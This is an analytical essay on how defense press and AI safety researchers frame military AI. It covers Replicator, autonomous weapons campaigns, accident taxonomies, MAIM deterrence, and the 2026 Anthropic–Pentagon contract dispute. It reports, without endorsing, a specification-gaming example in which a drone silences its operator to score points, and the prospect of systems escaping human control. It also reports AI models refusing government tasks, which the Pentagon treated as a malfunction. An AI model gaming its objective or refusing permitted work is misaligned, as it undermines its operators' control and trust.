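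Most of the effects of the Maven protest did not last. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, and in 2024 it gave Palantir, a data analysis company, a contract worth up to $480 million for the software. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and by that December the Pentagon was offering its staff a version of Google's Gemini. In his speech at SpaceX a month later, Hegseth said, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." His strategy does not mention the 2020 principles by name, but it requires officials to bring all existing AI policy into line with the new approach. Reporting and protest changed the supplier and probably contributed to new rules, but a later administration that saw the rules as a handicap could set them aside.

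### Replicator by the numbers

The Pentagon framed Replicator as a race, and the press repeated that framing. Hicks named the rival, the weapon and the date, and there is no sign that any article prompted the program. Members of Congress were initially unsure what she had announced, and at an October 2023 House subcommittee hearing, the chairman, Mike Gallagher, set out to learn what Replicator was and whether it could work. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) offered companies a technology summit and a call for proposals, and repeated the aim of countering China's numerical advantage.

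Hicks had set a number and a deadline, so in August 2025 reporters could check whether the Pentagon had met them. Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, quoted the program's former director, T.S. Allen, who said that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and had been on track to meet the goal when he left a few months earlier. Two weeks later DefenseScoop (2025) reported that current and former officials also put the deliveries in the hundreds. The exact figure is classified, but Hicks had promised "multiple thousands," which means at least 2,000, and "hundreds" means at most 999, so the Pentagon had delivered less than half of what she promised.

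Officials described the same result more favorably. Hegseth had told Congress in June that Replicator had made "enormous strides," according to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, which set his claim against the lower count from the Congressional Research Service. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Replicator's defenders saw changing how the Pentagon buys technology as its more important purpose. Hicks had expressed a similar aim at the launch, before the missed deadline, when she said she wanted to speed up the "too-slow shift" toward small, cheap weapons. Progress toward that aim is much harder to check than a number of drones. *Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a study published by Harvard's Belfer Center, traced the program's mixed results to four challenges and five things that helped.

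All of these accounts judged Replicator mainly by how much it delivered and how fast. These are the race frame's standards, by which a drone delivered on time counts as a success even if it crashes. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal examined whether the drones worked. According to DroneXL's summary of that report, *Pentagon AI Drone Program Faces Major Setbacks* (2025), several of the drones chosen for Replicator had repeatedly failed in testing, and the Pentagon had moved the program to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to speed it up before a 2027 deadline.

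The Pentagon's main public response to those failures was a reorganization meant to speed up work, rather than the additional testing that a reader who favors the reliability frame would have expected. That may have been reasonable if slow purchasing was the real obstacle, as DroneXL's mention of "procurement missteps" suggests. But the race frame makes the choice almost automatic, because any late program seems to need more speed, whatever caused the delay.

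Hicks said in 2024 that Replicator would cost about $1 billion over two fiscal years. The $53.6 billion request for autonomous drones is more than 50 times as large, though it covers far more programs and is only a request. The growth in funding is the clearest change of the period, and coverage of China's arsenal may have helped build support for it in Congress. The war in Ukraine probably did more to build that support, since anyone could watch cheap drones destroying tanks.

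### A drone office and a new command

On July 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced another reorganization of its drone programs. A Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems would take over nearly all of them, except the largest aircraft and ships, and report to the deputy secretary. "Adversaries collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year," the chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in the announcement. Seapower Magazine's *Department of War Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) reprinted the announcement, labeled it as the department's, and cited no other source. Parnell did not give an American total for comparison, or say how many of the adversaries' drones were small ones that Russia builds to use up in Ukraine and that would be little help in a fight over Taiwan.

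Scanlon's article for C4ISRNet, published the next day, gave more detail. The new manager can approve a drone for each stage of development, order the armed services to shift money between programs, and stop any system from reaching the field. The same official will be responsible for speeding up drone development and for holding back bad drones. Other parts of the Pentagon must clear their drone plans with the office before they talk to Congress, which could make it harder for lawmakers, and for the reporters who rely on them, to hear from officials who disagree.

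Scanlon also raised the question of oversight, noting near the end that Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30 in 2025, whereas the new drone office is exempt from staff cuts. The figures came from a federal audit released two days before his article. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the testing office was watching only 15 of about 110 programs on one fast-track route. The Government Accountability Office (2026) found that the cuts limited how closely the testing office could examine weapons, and reported that some of the office's staff feared the armed services might use the fast track to avoid certain tests. The services run their own tests, so the other 95 or so programs may still be tested, but they lack an independent check.

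Trade reports on the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on September 30, said less about failure. Vincent's DefenseScoop article that day mentioned "severe technical and structural bottlenecks" in buying drones, but not testing or malfunctions. It reported that Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, was a special guest at the speech and would help lead a related project on the future of warfare, but not that Anduril's drones and software had failed in several military trials the year before. Her December article on the leaked memo did not discuss malfunctions either, but it reported an option in the memo that officials had not advertised, which was for Hegseth to delegate existing powers to the command if Congress fails to pass the necessary law. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported that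 each service would set up its own component of the command.

The gap has innocent explanations. A command that does not yet exist has had no accidents, and a reporter writing a short news story about a leaked memo has to explain the memo. Scanlon also had a recent audit to draw on, and Vincent may have had nothing comparable. Four or five articles are too few to show how the trade press generally treats the subject, but they suggest that reporters cover failures when an audit or a leak reveals them, and that announcements will rarely mention them.

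So far the 2026 changes are to offices, powers and budget requests. The command is not due to begin operating until October 2027. Its mission, according to the memo, is to build cheap drones in large numbers while "winning the cost exchange," which means making the enemy spend more to stop a drone than the United States spends to send it. Suppose a $30,000 drone forces the enemy to fire a $100,000 interceptor. If one drone in four breaks down on the way, each one that arrives has cost $40,000, which still favors the sender. If four in five break down, each arrival costs $150,000 and the sender loses the exchange. So even a reporter who fully accepts the race frame would need to ask how often the drones fail.

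## How AI safety researchers address defense audiences

AI safety researchers study how AI systems fail or escape human control, and many of them want developers to move more slowly. Hegseth's 2026 strategy for the Pentagon lists testing among the "blockers" to eliminate. Researchers who want defense officials to listen have therefore had to choose between publicly criticizing the framing of AI development as a race and working within it.

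### A letter and a film

AI researchers released the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* at a conference in Buenos Aires on July 28, 2015. They called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control" and predicted that such weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow," cheap enough for terrorists and warlords. They framed the issue as an arms race that nobody should start. They also said they feared a public backlash that would hurt their field.

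Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who later criticized ATLAS, helped lead the campaign. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an essay about what he learned from it, Russell (2022) counts 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people among the signatories. He came to think that campaigners had made a "strategic mistake" by concentrating on weapons that hit civilians by accident. He preferred to appeal to governments' self-interest. A drone smaller than a tin of shoe polish could kill a person with three grams of explosive, a shipping container might hold a million of them, and nobody would need to supervise each one. That would make them cheap weapons of mass destruction. His precedent was biological weapons, which President Nixon renounced in 1969 after scientists warned the White House that they would become cheap and widespread.

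When Russell made this case to diplomats in Geneva in 2015, it pleased the ambassadors from Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not the Americans or the British. He suspected the two countries wanted to stay ahead of any enemy who might build such weapons. If so, they had considered their self-interest, as he asked, and reached the opposite conclusion from his.

Some officials responded to concerns Russell had not raised. In an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Russell said a very senior Pentagon official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet (Crowder, 2017). He later told a UK Parliament committee that Michael Fallon, the British defense secretary, had responded in 2016 to AI researchers who wanted a ban by saying, "It is too soon to ban something we simply cannot define."

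Russell used *Slaughterbots*, a film funded by the Future of Life Institute, to show people what he meant. It opens with a fictional chief executive demonstrating a palm-sized drone that recognizes a face and blasts a hole in the skull. Swarms of the drones then kill members of Congress and university students. The film soon had millions of views, and Russell was pleased that stills from it began to replace Terminators in news illustrations. Many of his colleagues thought the sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador in Geneva dismissed the film as science fiction.

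Russell also argued that such a drone would not need to be reliable, because if each one succeeds 80 percent of the time, an attacker can send three. At least one would then succeed 99.2 percent of the time if their failures were independent. They probably would not be, because identical software tends to make identical mistakes, as Scharre had warned in his 2016 report. But an attacker who doesn't care about hitting the wrong person can tolerate many failures, so the reliability frame offers little protection against this kind of weapon.

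Scharre objected to the film in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), written for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. "As a piece of propaganda, it works great," he wrote, but as an argument for a ban it "fails miserably." He accepted that engineers could build the drone. According to passages reproduced in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), he rejected four other assumptions:

- Governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction.
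- Nobody would have an effective defense.
- Governments could not keep military weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists could coordinate attacks on a large scale.

He thought chicken wire might defeat the drones in the film.

Russell replied in IEEE Spectrum the following month with Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Their strongest point was that a treaty could prevent the worst attacks by stopping mass production, even if hobbyists could still build a few drones at home. As Russell had explained to Crowder, someone who wants a few dozen killer drones can hire pilots, so autonomy matters most to an attacker with tens of thousands. Only a large manufacturer could supply that many. He compared such a treaty to the ban on chemical weapons, whose recipes are easy to find but which no country now mass-produces. He also said he knew of no effective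 defense against a large swarm, though he acknowledged that some of the relevant research was classified.

In his closing piece (CNAS, 2018), Scharre called the reply thorough and wrote that the disagreement was as much about politics and "how human institutions react to technology" as about engineering. He was right, so the researchers' credentials gave them authority on only part of the dispute. Thousands of AI experts can testify that a drone is feasible, but they have no special knowledge of whether a government would buy a million of them. In a passage from *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reprinted on a US military information site, Scharre predicted larger drone attacks by armed groups, though not on the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

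The film did reach defense readers. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* retold its plot and warned that swarms aimed at crowds would be "nearly impossible to defend against." But readers could take an article about terrorists as a case for better defenses at least as easily as a case for a treaty.

By late 2019 some campaigners were looking for a compromise. Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston, where they discussed banning only small weapons that target people. Their model was an 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles lighter than 400 grams. A minimum size would ban the swarms in the film but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter jets. Russell thought this was better than nothing but worried that it would accept in principle that a machine may decide whom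 to kill. In *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, Trager proposed another alternative to a ban, stopping the weapons from spreading to more countries.

The campaign made autonomous weapons well known and gave editors a better image of them than the Terminator. It did not persuade the American government, which still opposed a binding treaty when Russell wrote his essay.

### Technical failure as mission risk

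Other researchers described the danger in terms that military planners already used. The most influential example is *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig accepted that the United States has good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals, but argued that superiority is "not synonymous with security." Better weapons may deter attacks but cannot deter accidents. New technology also spreads to countries that may spend less on safety, and every additional user creates more ways for complicated machines to interact badly. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to produce more accidents, including some that begin abroad.

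Danzig predicted that the national security establishment would sometimes "lose control of what it creates." He meant accidents, sabotage and unexpected effects of many systems acting together. Skeptical military officers could accept these risks without believing that AI would turn against humanity.

Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) opened by asking how to stop "a Terminator scenario," then turned to Danzig's more ordinary concern. "Error is as important as malevolence," he told the outlet. In one example, software mistakes construction workers carrying pipes for insurgents with rocket launchers. An officer has to approve the attack, but everything the officer knows about the target comes from the same software. The article explains the weakness of human control better than most trade stories do, and the Terminator reference may have drawn more readers.

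The report also reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research organization, IARPA, used before launching new programs. Its questions included whether the United States would regret developing a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the program. The checklist is evidence that at least one agency routinely considered such concerns before Danzig published.

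Danzig admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks he described, which left officials with no figure to weigh against the drawbacks of delay. His hardest recommendation, that the United States help its opponents avoid accidents, is also difficult to reconcile with racing against them.

CSET went further in adapting technical research for officials. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) illustrates three categories from AI safety research with short stories. The missile defense example below comes from that paper; the other two apply its definitions to drones.

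| Type of failure | Meaning | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | An unusual input makes the system malfunction | Missile defense software mistakes glare for launches and fires interceptors, which China takes for an attack |
| Specification | The system pursues something slightly different from what its designers wanted | A drone earns more points by silencing its operator, as in Colonel Hamilton's story |
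| Assurance | People cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs | A swarm changes targets faster than its operator can follow |

The missile story resembles the 1983 Petrov incident, except that no duty officer is there to doubt the computer. In another of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an Air Force targeting program and work out which painted patterns will fool it. They paint "enemy" patterns on school buses and "non-enemy" patterns on their own vehicles. American analysts, working in a hurry, approve every strike, and the strikes kill 140 children. The scenario combines the exploitation and reliability frames.

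The trade magazine National Defense interviewed Helen Toner about the brief, according to CSET's website. Arnold and Toner recommended sharing information about accidents and near misses, funding safety research, and investing in standards and testing. The Senate's 2026 draft defense bill would have the Pentagon keep a record of failures and near misses. The brief may have influenced the bill, but lawmakers could also have taken the idea from aviation, which has long kept such records.

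Some defense industry writers now describe the same failures. Seraphin and Miles wrote *Toward a Balanced Approach* for a research institute of the National Defense Industrial Association, a trade group. They warn that a system whose performance measures do not match policy will drift into unintended behavior. This is the specification problem, though they don't use the term. They also interviewed twelve experts on AI and autonomy, and reported that policy and military voices often overwhelm technical ones when the groups meet. Twelve interviews are few, but the finding may explain why researchers choose their wording so carefully.

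Adapting an argument for a defense audience can also make a danger look smaller than the writer believes it is. *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* was written for national security readers, then reposted on a forum popular with AI safety researchers. The essay focused on cheap drones, which security readers could already see in Ukraine. The forum version added a note that the "ceiling of war is much, much higher than autopilot quadcopters," so only its readers learned that the writer expected much worse.

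### The funder behind the advice

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, paid for much of this work. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of its funding.

| Period | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2018 | CNAS | $660,352 | Danzig's report, a workshop and talks to officials |
| 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Founding the think tank |
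| 2021 | CSET | $46.9 million | General support |
| 2023–2025 | RAND | $27 million | Technology policy training, research and a new center |

Toner, who co-wrote the CSET brief, had earlier handled the first CNAS grant at Open Philanthropy. The grant covered the report and about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Scharre hosted the launch, and CNAS (2018) listed a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and officials from IARPA and DARPA among the panelists.

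Seven months later, Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CSET with Matheny as its director. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains that the funder shared the view in *Technology Roulette* that security officials focus too much on superiority, and feared that pursuing superiority alone could make AI accidents much more likely. It also worried that CSET might attract regulation too early, and it promised to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House and then RAND, but Open Philanthropy gave CSET more money in 2021. It also gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023 to spend at his discretion, along with four smaller gifts.

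Such clearly documented influence is rare in this history. A funder paid a respected former official to make an argument, cited the argument as a reason to found a think tank, and hired experts from inside the government to run it. The funder published the amounts and its reasons, which the defense contractors in the Quincy Institute's studies seldom do. CSET's main funder was also worried about treating AI as a competition, the framing CSET measured when it counted "AI Competition" articles. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but readers should know about it.

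*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the network would lead policymakers to prioritize the risk of an AI apocalypse over other concerns and would benefit leading AI companies with ties to the funder.

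An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that the fellowship belonged to a separate organization, the Horizon Institute, and that the funder "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement," according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Horizon said it did not screen fellows for ideology or pursue particular policies. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. That split counters a charge of partisanship, but not Bordelon's charge that the fellows shared a view of AI, which people in both parties can hold.

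Later criticism concentrated on RAND. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarized Politico's reporting on RAND's part in the AI order. A spokesperson answered that RAND's job was to research important topics and share the results. In September 2024 Senator Ted Cruz sent Matheny five demands for information, including a list of everyone at RAND who had worked with the federal government, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

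CSET and its critics often cited the same facts. In 2021 CSET proudly announced that its former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. A later Washington Examiner investigation treated such moves as a way for a funder to shape policy. It cited Ben Buchanan as an example, because Georgetown kept paying his salary while he worked for the government. But the government reimbursed Georgetown every month, so the arrangement is weak evidence that a donor was paying a federal official. The funder's own explanation of why it wanted well-advised officials is stronger evidence for the Examiner's view.

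### Deterrence by sabotage

In their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to turn AI safety into a problem of grand strategy. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research group. Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the Defense Innovation Board when it drafted the Pentagon's AI principles. Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which sells to the military. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They proposed that countries deter one another from rushing to build it, keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and compete in safer ways, such as making more of their own chips.

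Their case for deterrence runs as follows:

1. A country that built superintelligence first might dominate every other country. If it lost control of the system, everyone might suffer.
2. Rivals would find either result intolerable, so they would have a strong reason to stop the project.
3. They could probably do it. Spies could steal plans, hackers could corrupt the training, and missiles could destroy a data center or its power supply.
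4. A government that expects such an attack has little to gain from a rush for dominance.
5. Each side therefore holds back, as nuclear powers do when they know that a first strike would bring retaliation.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that the United States and China already deter each other from seeking AI dominance because each could sabotage the other's projects. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction," or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. To make it more stable, they wanted governments to agree on which projects are threatening, make clear how a response would escalate, and build data centers far from cities. They opposed a secret American crash program because China would probably notice and try to sabotage it.

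The paper presented loss of control as a reason for deterrence, which security officials understand well. It also gave a government that fears losing the race a reason to slow down. But critics questioned nearly every step of its argument.

One problem is timing. Suppose Chinese leaders rate the harm from American dominance at 100 and the harm from the conflict that sabotage might start at 60. If sabotage is sure to work, they should attack only when they think the American project is more than 60 percent likely to succeed. By the time they are that confident, it may be too late. A quiet cyberattack with an expected harm of 5 would be worthwhile against any project with more than a 5 percent chance of success. That could include a lot of ordinary commercial research, so they may use such attacks too often.

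David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence to be extremely dangerous, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need clearer limits, set earlier in development. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellites can photograph a missile silo, but a decisive improvement in an algorithm may leave no visible trace. A government could therefore miss a real threat or attack in response to one that doesn't exist.

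The comparison with nuclear weapons is also weaker than it looks. MAIM threatens an attack on a project that has not yet harmed anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack and requires no action while the peace holds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, writing for RAND in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), doubted that such threats would be stabilizing. Sabotage would also become harder if companies spread their training across many sites, and a country that feared an attack would have a good reason to do this.

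Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work with imperfect information and that the alternatives are worse. Uncertainty about how much a rival will tolerate can make a government cautious, but it also causes most of the accidental wars imagined by writers using the escalation frame. Their argument depends on credible threats to bomb data centers, so defense readers who accept it must accept a new danger to avoid another.

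### From "safety" to "security"

Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025. On February 14, during the Munich Security Conference, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on national security risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and hidden flaws in foreign AI.

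Both institutes kept testing advanced models. The British one also continued to study loss of control, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for alignment research. The new names therefore protected at least some of the old work, which might have been easier to attack under a label that politicians associated with censorship and regulation.

The British institute's decision to drop bias from its focus may matter more for defense than it seems. In one of Arnold and Toner's scenarios, a skin cancer app trained mainly on data from northern Europeans misses cancers on darker skin. A targeting program trained on pictures from one region could similarly misjudge who is carrying a weapon elsewhere. Officials might call the first case bias and the second a security problem, although the engineering fault is the same.

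Think tanks changed their emphasis too. CNAS (2024) argued that debates about AI often overlook catastrophic risks that matter to national security. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), also for CNAS, presents managing AI risks in its subtitle as a way "to Drive American Leadership." CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence Security and Stability* project, which Coefficient Giving supports, still has "safety" in its web address. *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) lists loss of control alongside cyberattacks on infrastructure as a reason to require companies to report incidents.

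The new wording gives officials a reason to care about safety even if they distrust the word "safety". But it makes the case for safety depend on whether it helps the United States lead the race. An official who accepts a precaution for that reason can drop it if someone shows that it slows the country down.

### The charge of "safety revisionism"

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute think AI safety groups have done real damage by entering this debate. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they point out that the military already had a safety discipline, and that it was stricter than what AI companies offer.

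Their argument begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that technical experts should estimate how likely a machine is to hurt people, and society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. This gave engineers a number to meet, which they could not change just because a reactor was behind schedule.

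No government has set such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organizations have instead set their own standards, shaped by a supposed arms race and by speculation about human extinction. They say these groups also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and changed their meaning. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company publishes a "safety case" showing that its chatbot will not help a terrorist make a virus, an officer might assume that the chatbot is also fit to identify trucks in drone video, a use nobody has tested. Khlaaf and Myers West call this change in standards and terms "safety revisionism" and warn that it could leave the United States with weaker defenses than a slower approach would.

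Older safety methods do not fit the new machines very well. Arnold and Toner agree that AI engineers can use many principles of reliability engineering, but they list failures that those principles were not designed for, such as painted patterns that fool a camera. Werner Dahm warned the Air Force in 2010 about the difficulty of verifying adaptable machines, long before AI companies had safety teams. Traditional standards also failed to prevent deaths caused by the Patriot missile system. Khlaaf and Myers West could fairly reply that a machine should not be used in weapons until someone can verify it.

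These critics also group together people with different aims. Danzig, Arnold and Toner all asked for more testing or better safeguards, and Open Philanthropy founded CSET partly because it distrusted the pursuit of superiority. The criticism fits companies that sell models to the military much better than it fits these writers.

Still, Hegseth's 2026 strategy gives the critique some support. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment," using the safety researchers' own term for what he was willing to sacrifice. The phrase makes the risk sound minor, and it would have been harder to dismiss if he had called it "an unknown rate of attacks on the wrong target." But Hegseth had already cut the Pentagon's testing office in 2025, and nothing suggests that he relied on AI safety researchers to do so.

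### A committee in the defense act

A Pentagon steering committee is the clearest sign that Congress has taken up the researchers' concerns. A bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced in the U.S. Congress (2025) on July 31 would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee." The version in the annual defense act, which became law that December, gave it a vaguer name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee." DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) kept the original term in its headline.

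According to Lawfare, the committee of senior officials must forecast how AI will develop, assess adversaries' progress, analyze threats, write policies to reduce risks, and plan for systems such as artificial general intelligence. Those duties combine the race frame with safety researchers' concerns. A separate section of the act creates a team to assess the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*.

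Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, listed the steering committee among five policy wins and said it had helped the section on assessing AI systems survive negotiations between the House and Senate. Lobbying groups have a reason to claim credit, so this is good evidence that advocates wanted the provisions but weaker evidence that they caused them. Even so, the term "artificial general intelligence" came to Congress from AI researchers and companies, and it would have looked strange in a defense bill a few years earlier.

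AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* says the committee must meet quarterly and report to Congress by January 31, 2027, but the law gives it little power over programs. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements.

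## The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in the defense press

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy also required officials to write an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The military could then use a model for anything the law permits, regardless of its supplier's rules. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on two exceptions. Within two months, the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic had sued in two federal courts.

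### From a contract clause to a blacklist

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and for a long time the Pentagon did not seem to object. According to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it added an agreement worth up to $200 million.

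That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then spent three months trading emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. By an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable," but said that no supplier would hold "veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defense work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Axios'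 *Scoop* (2026) reported that on February 25 the Pentagon asked two large contractors how much they relied on Claude.

Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company. The formal paperwork, dated March 3, relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

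### An unreliable model or an unreliable supplier

The day before the deadline, Amodei (2026) published his reasons in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He wrote that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," but thought such weapons might "prove critical for our national defense." He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to help make the models more reliable. His objection to mass surveillance was about rights. He argued that AI could assemble records the government buys without a warrant into a picture of anyone's life, and that this was legal only because the law had not caught up.

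Amodei's argument about weapons fits the reliability frame, though he presented it within the race frame. He opened with his belief in using AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries" and listed what Anthropic had done to protect America's lead. He gave no error rate for Claude on any task, including identifying targets, so readers had to take his word about its reliability. Companies rarely have a motive to exaggerate their products' faults, so his admission is more believable than most vendors' claims, although Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for caution.

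The Pentagon's first argument was that military decisions belong to elected leaders and the officials they appoint, who are accountable for how the country fights, and not to a software company. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions. But Michael said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two rules. Anthropic later said it had never wanted a part in "operational decision-making". Both accounts could be true, because a company that doesn't want to manage operations can still become involved in them if officers have to call it for exceptions.

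The second argument was about security. In a memorandum dated March 2, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party." He was using the exploitation frame, with an American supplier in place of the enemy. On CNBC, in remarks quoted by Gizmodo, he said more mildly that Anthropic's policy preferences were "baked into the model" and could leave troops with "ineffective weapons."

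The milder version of the argument is stronger because it does not require anyone at Anthropic to sabotage anything. For example, an analyst might ask a model to rank 40 possible targets, and it might decline to rank one building because it is next to a school. The company may consider this a safeguard that worked, but an officer whose troops are taking fire from the building would consider it a malfunction. Testing would catch some of these refusals, but probably not the rarest ones.

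Other companies also train their models to refuse some requests, so the possibility of refusal is a reason to test every supplier's model and keep a backup. To justify singling out Anthropic, the Pentagon needed evidence that the company's models or conduct were worse than its competitors'.

### Two courts, opposite answers

Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California did not think the Pentagon had that evidence. She had suspended the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Anthropic had shown, without contradiction, that it could not reach, change or shut down a model running on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the Pentagon typed into Claude. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new model before anyone used it for operations. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box"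 model.

The remaining issue was trust, and Lin found it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, a day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." By April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency was deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

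Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals reached the opposite result on the other designation, based on much of the same history. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude.

| Question | California, August 27 | Appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
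| Had Claude refused government work? | Yes, at a health agency that was using the commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix it | Yes, more than once, which showed that built-in limits could block a task |
| Did a question about Claude's use in a military operation matter? | Little, since Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection to that use | Yes, since it left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would perform |
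| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The law in the California case covers the risk that an adversary may "subvert" a national security system. The 2018 law in the appeals case covers anyone who may "manipulate" information technology. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority read "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. By that definition, a company that trains its own model to decline certain tasks is manipulating it. CCIA is a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, so it is not neutral, but it quotes the opinion closely.

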